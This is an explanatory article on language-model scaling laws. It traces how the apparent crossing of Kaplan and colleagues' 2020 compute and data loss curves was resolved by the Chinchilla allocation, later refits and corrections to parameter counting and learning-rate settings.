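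Nostalgebraist judged that larger models were still the best investment at the scale of GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models, but that the full GPT-3 already learned so efficiently that this reasoning no longer applied. Nostalgebraist said the merging hypothesis might be wrong, but predicted that if it was right, training Transformers on text alone would not stay productive for long after GPT-3, and a noticeably smarter GPT-4 would probably have to learn from images or other kinds of data as well. Nostalgebraist added that this would not refute the idea that scale improves models, because developers would need to scale data instead.

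This forecast relied on claims about both the curves and the amount of text that exists. Nostalgebraist counted about 238 billion distinct tokens in GPT-3's training data and put the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at 410 billion. These figures seemed to leave some room for growth, but not several orders of magnitude. However, the 410 billion tokens were only the portion OpenAI had kept after filtering, and the unfiltered archive was much larger.

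Expectations depended more on the estimate of the text supply than on the curves. On the data curve, going from 300 billion tokens to 3 trillion lowers the best possible loss from 1.64 to 1.32 nats, nearly as large an improvement as 100 times more compute would bring on the old compute curve. Someone who fully accepted the merging hypothesis could still expect large gains from text if another few trillion tokens of reasonable quality existed.

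### Finding more text, or choosing it better

Most of the replies to nostalgebraist's post were about data. Gwern agreed that a slower, data-limited trend would take over as models approached the best use of each example, and suggested active learning, in which the training process selects the most useful examples. A small GPT model could filter Common Crawl by discarding text that was too easy for it to predict, so that the larger model would spend its compute on text it could still learn from.

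Nostalgebraist replied that this would help only if models learned most of what they could from an example on the first pass and there was more data than anyone could train on even once. Video might meet both conditions, since it is plentiful and highly repetitive. Nostalgebraist expected the surplus of text to run out soon, because GPT-3's training run was already the same order of magnitude as Common Crawl. If a lab is going to use all its text, throwing some away only makes the dataset smaller.

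Specialised collections were one possible way to fill the gap. The Pile, an open dataset, had added large amounts of material from individual sources such as the code-hosting site GitHub. Nostalgebraist worried that these sources would help mainly within their own subjects, whereas a general web crawl covers many subjects without anyone having to think of them in advance.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that the whole point of large models is that what they learn in one area transfers to others. GitHub holds far more than source code, since people also use it to report bugs, argue, organise protests and share banned books. In the commenter's view, a model trained on hundreds of gigabytes of such material would learn general reasoning as well as programming. This matters for the forecast because L(D) treats all tokens as interchangeable. If a token from GitHub lowers the loss on general web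 text much less than a token from the web does, adding a trillion GitHub tokens will reduce that loss by less than the formula predicts.

Other commenters pointed out that selecting text by difficulty would favor random noise, which is the hardest text to predict and from which a model learns nothing. One suggestion was to record how a small model's loss on each example changed during training. A larger model would then train on the examples where the small model had been improving fastest when its overall loss matched the larger model's current loss. Others proposed giving more weight to high-quality sources, letting the model look things up, or building programs that generate examples for subjects the web covers poorly.

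One commenter gave an example of poor coverage. GPT-3 could not work out which direction a mountain was in when told that you are facing north and the mountain is to your left. The commenter suspected that such puzzles were too rare on the web for GPT-3 to learn the idea, and that a model able to detect its weakness could look for more examples during training. Someone later replied that GPT-3 now answered correctly, though this was probably a version further trained to follow instructions.

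Another reply questioned Gwern's description of models approaching the "intrinsic entropy" of text. L(D) is the best loss for a finite amount of data, while the entropy is the limit with unlimited data, so a model can reach L(D) and still be far from the entropy. The merging hypothesis therefore doesn't support the conjecture that performance peaks at the crossing, even though both imply that training larger models on the same text eventually stops helping.

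### A kink in the laws

In an exchange about forecasts that compare neural networks with the human brain, nostalgebraist described the crossing as a "kink point" between two rules for choosing model size. The first rule assumes unlimited text and divides compute between a larger model and more training steps. The second assumes a limited supply of text and gives the largest model worth training on it. Below the kink, a compute-optimal run has enough text for its model, so the first rule is useful. Above it, there is too little text for such a run, so the second rule sets the model size.

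Nostalgebraist illustrated the second rule with a map of the loss that has model size on one axis and data on the other. The lines of equal loss are nearly L-shaped because the loss depends almost entirely on the scarcer resource. With a trillion tokens, for example, the joint law predicts that making the model a thousand times larger, from 10^12 to 10^15 parameters, lowers the loss by only about 5%, from 1.53 to 1.46 nats.

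However, the corners of these lines are rounded. Where model size and data limit the loss equally, the joint law predicts a loss about 7% higher than either limit would give alone. An actual loss curve would probably bend gradually over several orders of magnitude of compute, and the start of the bend would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fitting error.

The corners on the map lie close to one token per parameter, and another participant thought this ratio was meaningful. Nostalgebraist replied that the ratio depends on the choice of units. If a data point were a passage of 1,000 tokens instead of a single token, the ratio would change a thousandfold, but the scaling law would stay the same. For the same reason, it isn't meaningful that Kaplan and colleagues' N* and D* both came out at about 10^12.

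### The same expectation for starlight

The idea that progress would slow after a crossing has since appeared outside language modelling. In *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra*, Różański and Ting predict a crossing at about 3 million spectra and a mean squared error of about 10^−8. They expect performance to keep improving after that, but only at the rate the data curve allows. If the amount of data keeps growing with compute as before, their exponents imply that ten times more compute will reduce the error by a factor of about 3 after the crossing, compared with 7 before it.

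Their experiments showed a small-scale version of this slowdown. Above about 10^17 operations, their best runs had to reuse the same 100,000 spectra, and including those runs in the compute fit lowered the exponent from 0.87 to 0.76. The shortage of new data slowed improvement but didn't stop it. However, this shortage came from a fixed dataset, not from the slow data growth that produces the crossing.

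In the stellar case, the two curves would meet while a better model could still remove most of the remaining error, so the crossing would not mark the point where nothing is left to learn. The spectra come from a physical simulation with numerical noise of about 10^−5 in the brightness values, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 10^−10. Różański and Ting describe the error at the crossing as already approaching this limit, but by their own figures it is still about 100 times larger.

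## How did the Chinchilla allocation move the crossing?

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a lab with more compute should split it about equally between a larger model and more text. With that allocation, the crossing of the two 2020 loss curves moves from 10^4 PF-days to around 10^36, or disappears, depending on which of the new exponents one uses. The same study replaced the separately fitted curves with a single formula for the loss, under which the curves do not cross at any scale.

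### Four hundred models and three methods

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 Transformers with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best allocation in three ways.

The first method resembles the 2020 envelope. The researchers trained each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets. For the second, they fixed nine budgets between about 0.07 and 35 PF-days and trained models of many sizes at each. They then fitted a parabola to the final losses at each budget to estimate which model size gives the lowest loss. The third method fits one formula to all the final losses.

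| Method | Exponent for model size | Data growth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest learning curve at each budget | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Formula fitted to all losses | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| The 2020 allocation | 0.73 | 0.27 |

By the first method, a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with a trillion on 21 trillion. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these figures. When the second method was repeated on other text, the optimal number of tokens grew as compute to the power of 0.50 for a web crawl and 0.47 for computer code. Pearce and Song, and separately Porian and colleagues, have since traced the disagreement with the 2020 allocation mainly to details of how Kaplan and colleagues counted and tuned.

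Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the two allocations. At 10^21 operations, or about 12 PF-days, the compute-optimal model has 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 laws and 2.86 billion under the first new method. They trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

The larger test used the compute budget of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Training Gopher took about 6,700 PF-days, a little below the predicted crossing. Under the 2020 plan, the same compute would go to roughly 500 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, assuming training at the critical batch size. Hoffmann and colleagues instead trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

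Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of The Pile. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher, a difference in loss of about 0.08 nats. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 BIG-bench tasks.

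The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla used a different optimizer, which improved its loss somewhat, and a slightly different mix of text. With four times as much training data, it was also more likely to have seen some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on the exam-style results than on the loss. There were also only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, they show that the 2020 allocation was far from the best at a budget close to the crossing, which is enough to undermine a prediction that depends on following it.

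### The new exponents in the old curves

With the 2020 loss curves, the extrapolated lines cross at higher compute only if the data growth exponent is below about 0.53. The three Chinchilla estimates of this exponent fall on both sides of that threshold.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 1 PF-day of compute is enough to train a model with about 850 million parameters on 17 billion tokens. The table keeps both of Kaplan and colleagues' loss curves and that starting point, and changes only the data growth exponent. The figures are calculated from published constants and do not appear in the papers.

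| Data growth exponent | Compute at the crossing (PF-days) |
|---|---|
| 0.27 (2020) | 6 × 10^3 |
| 0.47 (computer code) | 10^17 |
| 0.50 | 5 × 10^36 |
| 0.51 | 10^59 |
| 0.54 | no crossing at higher compute |

If training data grows as compute to the power 0.50, each tenfold increase in compute closes the gap between the curves by only about 0.6%, compared with 5.5% under the 2020 plan. Small changes to the other exponents can therefore move the crossing a long way or remove it. Replacing the data curve with the one from the 2020 joint fit, whose exponent is 0.103, removes the crossing. Replacing the compute exponent of 0.050 with the 0.054 that Kaplan and colleagues derived from learning curves lowers the crossing to about 10^14 PF-days.

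The crossing at 5 × 10^36 PF-days only illustrates how sensitive the crossing point is to the allocation, and it isn't a forecast. Both curves would predict a loss of about 0.04 nats there, which would make text almost perfectly predictable, so the formulas would have failed long before that point. The calculation also mixes two studies that used different text, tokenizers and ways of counting parameters. More importantly, the 2020 compute curve describes the losses of models trained under the 2020 methods, so changing the allocation should change that curve too.

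### Why one formula can't contradict itself

The formula from the third method is a joint law,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the form of their loss formula by splitting the loss into three parts. The first, E, is the loss of an ideal predictor, which they identify with the entropy of text. The second is the extra loss of the best possible Transformer with N parameters. The third is the extra loss from making a single pass over D tokens instead of training without limit. They assumed that model size affects only the second term and data only the third.

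In this law, the data-limited curve is what remains when N grows without limit:

L(D) = E + B/D^β.

Any real model has a finite N, so A/N^α is greater than zero and the model's loss is above L(D). This holds for every combination of N and D, including the compute-optimal ones, so the compute-optimal curve stays above the data-limited curve at every budget for any positive values of the constants.

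Hoffmann and colleagues trained for less than one epoch, so their L(D) is the limit for a single pass, unlike the 2020 data curve, which describes models that could train on the same text repeatedly. Repetition could only lower the best loss obtainable from D tokens, so the compute-optimal curve would stay above the resulting limit too.

The proof is easy because both curves come from the same formula. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted theirs to different sets of runs, so the two curves did not have to be consistent outside the range of the experiments. A commenter on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a 2022 blog post, wrote that the new laws "apparently resolve the contradiction". They do make the curves consistent with each other, but the formula could still be wrong about a model a thousand times larger than any used to fit it.

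### Parallel curves

The joint law also gives the distance between the curves. At a fixed compute budget, making the model 1% larger means training on about 1% fewer tokens. The parameter term A/N^α then shrinks by α percent and the data term B/D^β grows by β percent. At the best allocation these changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, at every budget. The reducible loss is the sum of the two terms, so along the compute-optimal path

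L(C) − E = (1 + β/α) × (L(D) − E).

As Pearce and Song set out, the reducible loss (the loss minus E) falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β) on both the compute-optimal and data-limited curves. The reducible loss on one curve is therefore a fixed multiple of that on the other, and plotting it on logarithmic axes gives two parallel straight lines.

In the notation used for the 2020 curves, the lines cross at higher compute if the data growth exponent is less than a/b, the compute exponent divided by the data exponent. Here a is αβ/(α+β) and b is β, so the threshold is α/(α+β), which is also the data growth exponent of the best allocation. The two are equal whatever the values of α and β, so comparing a Chinchilla exponent with the 2020 threshold of 0.53 misstates how close the newer law is to a contradiction.

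The curves don't look parallel when total loss is plotted, because both approach E and the gap between them, β/α times the data term, shrinks towards zero as compute grows.

### Two sets of constants

The distance between the lines depends on the constants, and the published ones were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 245 of the training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

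| | Original, unrounded | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Data growth exponent, α/(α+β) | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Parameter term ÷ data term, β/α | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Compute-optimal ÷ data-limited reducible loss | 1.84 | 2.05 |
| Exponent of reducible loss in compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |

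Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the original fit. The original paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the values small enough to meet its stopping condition. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this.

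The early stop also explains why the original study reported such a narrow interval for the model-size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the chart again and got an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, which closely agrees with the refit.

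The refit is also more consistent with the rest of the Chinchilla study. At Gopher's compute budget, its optimum is about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what Hoffmann and colleagues chose for Chinchilla. With the original constants, the optimum is about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens.

According to the refit, Gopher's parameter term is 0.050 nats and its data term is 0.132, so lack of text accounts for most of its reducible loss. Chinchilla's terms are 0.081 and 0.075, a ratio close to the predicted 1.05. The total loss falls from 2.00 to 1.97 nats. With the original constants, the improvement is 0.05 nats instead of 0.03. Both are small changes in loss, but Chinchilla gains more than seven points on MMLU.

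The next table shows both curves along each version's compute-optimal path. These losses aren't directly comparable with Kaplan and colleagues' values because the text and tokenizer differ.

| Compute (PF-days) | Original: compute-optimal loss | Original: data-limited loss | Refit: compute-optimal loss | Refit: data-limited loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 2.17 | 2.57 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 2.12 | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.98 |
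| 10,000 | 1.90 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 1.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

The compute-optimal losses of the two versions agree to within 0.01 nats at 1 PF-day but differ by about 0.08 nats at a million PF-days because the refit has a higher E. In the refit, the curves are 0.075 nats apart at 10,000 PF-days, which is the most that an infinitely large model could reduce the loss with one pass over the same 1.6 trillion tokens.

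The uncertainty in the refit matters much less here than it did for the 2020 crossing. The standard error on the exponent for model size is about 0.02, so β/α is roughly 1.05 ± 0.08. Including the five outliers raises β to 0.452 and the ratio of the two reducible losses from 2.05 to about 2.3. Neither the standard error nor the outliers would restore the crossing. However, inserting the refit's data growth exponent of 0.49 into the 2020 curves would make them cross at around 10^25 PF-days, which again shows why the two sets of laws shouldn't be mixed.

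The allocation is still uncertain at large scale. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, above 10^26 operations, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw that the best model size grew more slowly at high budgets than a single power law predicts. Their laws leave out this curvature, but it suggests that the best models at very large budgets may be smaller, and their datasets larger, than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies.

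### Kaplan's own joint law

The no-crossing argument doesn't depend on adding separate terms for parameters and data. It works for any joint law in which a larger model always has a lower loss, and the 2020 paper already contained one:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

For any finite N, the first term inside the brackets is positive, so the loss is above the data-limited curve, (D_c/D)^α_D. At the best allocation under this law, the compute-optimal loss is always about 9% above that curve. The two curves of total loss are parallel lines on a log-log plot because the formula has no irreducible-loss term, E.

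Kaplan and colleagues could still derive a contradiction because their compute curve and allocation did not come from this law. They measured both on runs with plentiful text and explained them with the learning-curve formula. That formula has no term for dataset size, so it places no limit on how much a huge model can learn from a modest amount of text.

At 10^6 PF-days, the compute curve predicts a loss of 1.33 nats, while the joint law, with the constants from its own fit, predicts 1.38 for a model trained according to the 2020 plan. The crossing was therefore an inconsistency between two parts of the same paper, of which only the joint law accounted for limited data.

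The joint law fitted all but the smallest dataset well, but Kaplan and colleagues had a weaker case for its exact form. They wanted the effect of overfitting to be proportional to 1/D for large datasets, but acknowledged that the theoretical support for this was limited. In a footnote, they mentioned a more symmetric formula, with separate exponents for parameters and data inside the brackets and a third exponent outside, but rejected it because it lacked the 1/D behaviour and needed an extra constant.

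### Where a bend could come from

Under each of these laws, the loss curve bends only when a lab departs from that law's compute-optimal path, for example by increasing its data as slowly as the 2020 plan does. The parameter term dominates at first and falls quickly, but the loss falls more slowly once the data term dominates.

Under Kaplan and colleagues' joint law, the loss under the 2020 plan would fall as about C^−0.055 at first and later as C^−0.028. The model-size and data terms inside the brackets are equal at about 80 PF-days. The bend is very gradual, because compute must grow by more than seven orders of magnitude for the ratio of the two terms to go from 10:1 to 1:10.

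The additive Chinchilla law predicts an even more gradual change. With the refitted constants, the same shift takes about 13 orders of magnitude of compute, and its midpoint is near 1 PF-day, inside the range of the 2020 experiments. The midpoint is approximate because the two studies counted parameters differently. Still, if this law is right, a lab following the 2020 plan wouldn't have seen anything special at 10^4 PF-days, and would already have been wasting compute on oversized models for several orders of magnitude.

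### Coupling parameters and data

The additive law assumes that the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much text it trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Skaling* (2026) by estimating how the loss surface curves across a grid of 404 existing training runs. They found that the benefit of a larger model varied with dataset size across the whole grid, and grew with more data over most of it.

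Their law raises the Chinchilla sum to a power, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

The formula reduces to the Chinchilla law when k = 1. Apart from the constant E, it is the symmetric formula that Kaplan and colleagues had set aside in 2020.

As N grows without limit, the loss falls towards (B/D^β)^k + E. Every finite model has a higher loss than that, so these curves can't cross either. Raising the sum to a positive power doesn't change which allocation minimises it, so the parameter term inside the brackets is still β/α times the data term. The reducible loss on the compute-optimal curve is therefore (1 + β/α)^k times the data-limited value. With Videau and colleagues' full-grid constants, this ratio is about 1.4 on the existing runs and 1.2 on a second grid of 134 runs they trained themselves. Under this law, compute-optimal models are much closer to the data limit than under the Chinchilla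 refit, where the ratio is two.

Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law and their own to part of a grid of runs and measured each law's average error on the rest. For runs inside the fitted range, the errors were about 0.8% for the Chinchilla law and 0.3 to 0.4% for theirs. For models larger than any in the fit, the Chinchilla error was 1.5% on the existing runs and theirs was 0.5%. The biggest difference was on the second grid, for runs larger in both parameters and data, where the Chinchilla error was 5.2% and theirs was 0.7%. On the equivalent test with the existing runs, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.5% and 2.3%.

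The Chinchilla law's errors are concentrated at the edges of the grid, where a model has far too little or far too much text for its size. This is a problem for the parallel-curves result because the data-limited curve describes an infinitely large model trained on a finite dataset, the most extreme case of too little text. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded also had too little text, with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The additive law probably describes compute-optimal models better than it describes the data-limited curve.

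The coupled law also has weaknesses. Its k is 0.31 to 0.45 on the two main grids but 0.77 on the original Chinchilla data, where the new law is hardly more accurate than the old one. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in training recipes partly explain this. The fits also don't determine E and k separately. On the existing grid, E drops from 0.45 to 0.03 when k is free to vary, and Videau and colleagues warn against concluding that the loss has no floor.

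The best allocation also differs between their grids. As compute grows, the ideal number of tokens per parameter falls on the existing runs (a data growth exponent of about 0.45) and rises on their own runs (about 0.54). The two exponents fall on opposite sides of the 2020 threshold, but the curves don't cross in either case.

### The tightest bottleneck

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, propose a law with a sharp corner. They picture a task as a long list of patterns, ordered from common to rare, with frequencies that fall as a power law. A model learns the common patterns first, and its reducible loss is the total frequency of the patterns it hasn't reached. Too few parameters, too little data and too few training steps each stop it at some point on the list. The earliest of these stopping points determines the loss, so

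L − E ≈ max(parameter term, data term, training term).

A finite model's loss can't fall below the data term here, but it can equal it. When parameters and data limit the loss, the best allocation makes their terms equal, because lowering only one of them wouldn't reduce the loss. The compute-optimal curve then lies on the data-limited curve at every scale. This resembles Henighan and colleagues' merging hypothesis, except that the curves are merged from the start. If data grew as slowly as under the 2020 plan, the loss curve would change slope abruptly where the data term became larger than the parameter term.

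The corner is partly an idealisation. Zou and colleagues prove only that the loss is within a constant factor of the largest term. Their proof uses the fact that the sum of three positive terms is at most three times the largest, so a smooth additive law satisfies the same theorem. The framework predicts the slopes on either side of a bend but not how sharp the bend is.

It also offers an explanation of the two allocations. If data is unlimited, the trade-off is between model size and training steps, and the best model size grows as C to the power α_τ/(α_N + α_τ), where α_τ and α_N are the exponents for training steps and model size. The 2020 learning-curve values, α_τ = 0.76 and α_N = 0.077, give 0.91, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found before correcting for batch size. If each token is used once, the trade-off is between model size and data, which gives the Chinchilla formula.

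Zou and colleagues tested the theory only on a synthetic task with 1,000 distinct tokens. The measured slopes matched the predictions well, but the researchers built the task to have the power-law frequencies that the theory assumes, and they did not fit the law to language models.

Other theoretical work supports both smooth and sharp forms. Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, review a simpler model that gives a smooth form, with loss proportional to (1/N + 1/D)^α. A rougher version of the argument gives the sharp form min(N, D)^−α, because a model can't learn more features than it has parameters or examples. The two expressions have the same slopes far from the corner and differ only near it. Sous and Winer's own model adds features that are rare but informative. A larger model can't recover a feature that never appears in the training data, and the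 exponents for parameters and data differ. They point out that a nearly even allocation doesn't prove that the two exponents are equal.

The curves do not cross under any of the four laws in the table. The third column shows what would happen under the 2020 plan, where data grows as C^0.27.

| Joint law | Compute-optimal loss compared with the data limit | Bend when data lags | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
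| Kaplan and colleagues | total loss 1.09 times as high | smooth, over about 7 orders of magnitude | good except on the smallest dataset |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | reducible loss 1.84 (original) or 2.05 (refit) times as high | smooth, over about 13 orders of magnitude | errors of 0.8% inside the fitted range, up to 5% outside |
| Videau and colleagues | reducible loss 1.2 to 1.4 times as high | smooth, over about 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | errors of 0.3 to 0.4% inside the fitted range, up to 2.3% outside |
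| Zou and colleagues | equal, up to a constant factor | sharp in the idealised law | tested on synthetic data only |

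## Was the crossing a product of how the 2020 curves were fitted?

The crossing was mostly a product of the fitting, because the 2020 plan for dividing compute between model size and training text gave too little of each larger budget to text. Kaplan and colleagues had undercounted the compute used by their smallest models and trained them with settings that suited larger ones. A missing constant in the loss formulas and learning rates that did not match the length of training also distorted the curves. But correcting those two problems while keeping the 2020 plan would leave the crossing within about an order of magnitude of 10^4 PF-days.

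### A learning curve with unlimited text

The contradiction is easiest to see in the learning-curve formula, L(N, S_min) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S_min)^0.76. Kaplan and colleagues fitted this formula to runs with plentiful text, but they fitted the data curve, L(D), to separate runs on limited text.

If the model is infinitely large, the first term disappears and the loss depends only on the number of updates. With S_c at 2,100, the formula gives a loss of 0.3 nats after 10^4 updates, which corresponds to a probability of about 74% for the correct next token.

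Comparing this with L(D) requires the number of tokens those updates process. A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of updates, and the 2020 formula for B_crit gives the size of each batch. The table shows the result for an infinitely large model.

| Minimum updates, S_min | Loss from the learning-curve formula | Tokens consumed | Loss allowed by L(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
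| 600 | 2.59 | 2.6 billion | 2.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.76 | 27 billion | 2.06 |
| 3,000 | 0.76 | 4.4 trillion | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 1,100 trillion | 0.75 |

The last row describes an absurd training run, since each batch would hold 57 billion tokens, more than twice the size of WebText2. Even with that much text, the learning-curve formula predicts less than half the loss that L(D) does. The two formulas already conflict after about 3 billion tokens, well within the amount of text used in 2020. For models of ordinary size, the first term keeps the predicted loss high enough that the conflict doesn't appear.

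Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula only to updates after the first 3,000, called its fits early in training mediocre, and warned that a compute formula derived from it should not be trusted for very large models.

They also connected the two laws in one place. A run on limited text, they reasoned, follows roughly the same learning curve as a run on unlimited text until it starts to overfit. The learning-curve formula therefore gives a lower bound on when early stopping should happen:

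S_stop ≳ S_c / [L(N, D) − L(N, ∞)]^(1/0.76).

The 2020 paper plots this bound against measured stopping points. For an infinitely large model trained on all 23 billion tokens of WebText2, the bound is about 800 updates, or 9.5 billion tokens at the critical batch size. By then, the learning curve has reached L(D), with more than half of the text still unread. The rest of the first pass would lower the loss further, so L(D) couldn't be the limit for that dataset. The paper's own formulas made this check possible.

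### Learning rates that were too high

The conflict above explains why the two formulas could disagree, but not why the 2020 plan called for so little text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the small amount of text to the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters. Training runs usually raise the learning rate from near zero during a warmup period and then lower it, because smaller steps late in training bring the loss down.

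Kaplan and colleagues mostly used one learning-rate schedule, with 3,000 updates of warmup followed by a cosine decay to zero. The full run lasted 250,000 updates, or 131 billion tokens. They measured the loss at 5 billion tokens partway through this run, when the learning rate was still close to its peak. A run planned for 5 billion tokens would have finished its decay by then and reached a lower loss.

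According to Hoffmann and colleagues, these readings made short training look worse than it was and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They tested schedules 1 to 5 times as long as the run and found that exceeding the run's length by more than 25% clearly worsened the final loss.

Porian and colleagues point out that that experiment shows the schedule affects the loss, but not that it affects the best model size. If the missing decay raises the loss of every run by about the same amount, the same model still has the lowest loss.

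Kaplan and colleagues had tried various learning-rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and concluded that the choice was mostly irrelevant under certain conditions. One condition was that the learning rate end near zero, which wasn't true of readings taken partway through a run. The group also hadn't tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped short of convergence.

Hoffmann and colleagues mentioned a second difference, in model size, which turned out to be more helpful in explaining why the results differed. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million.

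### The parameters left out

Pearce and Song traced most of the discrepancy to the decision to leave embedding parameters out of both model size and compute. The omission matters only for small models. From the list of models in the Chinchilla study, they estimated that

total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N excludes embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters. At 1.5 billion, the embeddings add less than 4%.

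Leaving out the embedding parameters changes which model looks best. Doubling N in a very small model increases its total size by only about 26%, since the embeddings grow as the cube root of N. But by the 2020 count it doubles the compute per token, so a fixed budget covers half as many tokens. Larger models therefore look inefficient at small budgets, and the apparent optimum is a very small model trained for a long time. As budgets grow, this distortion fades and the apparent best size catches up with the true one, so it seems to grow very quickly with compute.

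To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla joint law to generate learning curves for 20 imaginary models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, and analysed the curves as if they were the 2020 experiments. The exponent for model size came out at 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. The exponents built into the two versions of the law were only 0.46 and 0.51, so the counting method and the range of sizes had raised them to very close to the 2020 value of 0.73.

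The simulated relationship isn't really a power law. With the corrected constants, its local exponent is about 0.76 for the smallest models, rises slightly as the embeddings and the rest of the network become similar in size, and then falls to 0.51 for large models. A straight line fitted to the small-scale results would therefore be too steep when extended to a trillion parameters.

Pearce and Song also trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, on text from books. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and counting only the non-embedding ones gave 0.74. Both exponents come from the same training runs, so the difference is due entirely to which parameters were counted. However, the models were tiny and saw only 16 tokens of context, and the choice of which parameters to count matters most for models that small.

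The small runs also tested the learning-rate explanation. With all parameters counted, one cosine schedule per model gave an exponent of 0.46. Training each model six times, with schedules matched to six different training lengths, gave 0.49. Matching the schedules raised the exponent slightly, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall. A constant learning rate tuned for each model also gave 0.49, but using the same constant rate for every model gave 0.58.

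### One correction at a time

Porian and colleagues took a more direct approach, training models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, with compute budgets similar to those of the 2020 study. They began with settings close to the original ones and corrected them step by step, analysing over 900 training runs on two collections of web text.

The last column of the table shows where the crossing would be with the new data growth exponent at each stage. Like the calculation for Chinchilla, this one keeps both 2020 loss curves and starts from 17 billion tokens at 1 PF-day. The values are calculated from the published exponents and don't appear in the paper.

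| Stage | Exponent for model size | Data growth exponent | Crossing (PF-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings close to those of 2020 | 0.84 to 0.86 | about 0.15 | 4 × 10^2 |
| Count the output layer | 0.70 to 0.71 | 0.30 | 2 × 10^4 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 × 10^7 |
| Match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.43 | 10^10 |
| Tune the optimizer, without decay | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.50 | above 10^20 |

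The first correction adds the layer that turns the network's final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 compute formula ignored this layer, even though it uses compute on each token the model processes. Leaving it out reduces the parameter count of the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained from 5.2 million to 0.33 million, but reduces the largest model's count by only 8%.

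The warmup was also too long for small models. It lasted 3,000 updates of 524,288 tokens each, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which was at least as long as the best training run at small budgets. Small models therefore had to train on more text than they would otherwise have needed, to get past the warmup. Once budgets were large enough to avoid this problem, the best number of tokens grew only slowly, and the best model size seemed to grow quickly. Porian and colleagues replaced this warmup with one of one token per parameter.

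Matching the learning-rate decay to each run improved the losses but had little further effect on which model size was best, because practically all of the best runs had missed the decay. At these budgets they never used more than 10 billion tokens, by which point the 2020 schedule would have lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%.

The final step was to tune the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size. With the fixed 2020 batches, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates. The tuned batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. On one of the two datasets, the best number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 with the original settings, but only from 14 to 16 after this step. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the fit predicted a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's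 actual size. This step used a constant learning rate, so the Chinchilla allocation doesn't depend on careful learning rate decay.

The published crossing was calculated with the batch-corrected exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they kept their tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the original way of counting parameters, which left out the output layer. They attribute the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to the long warmup and the uncounted output layer.

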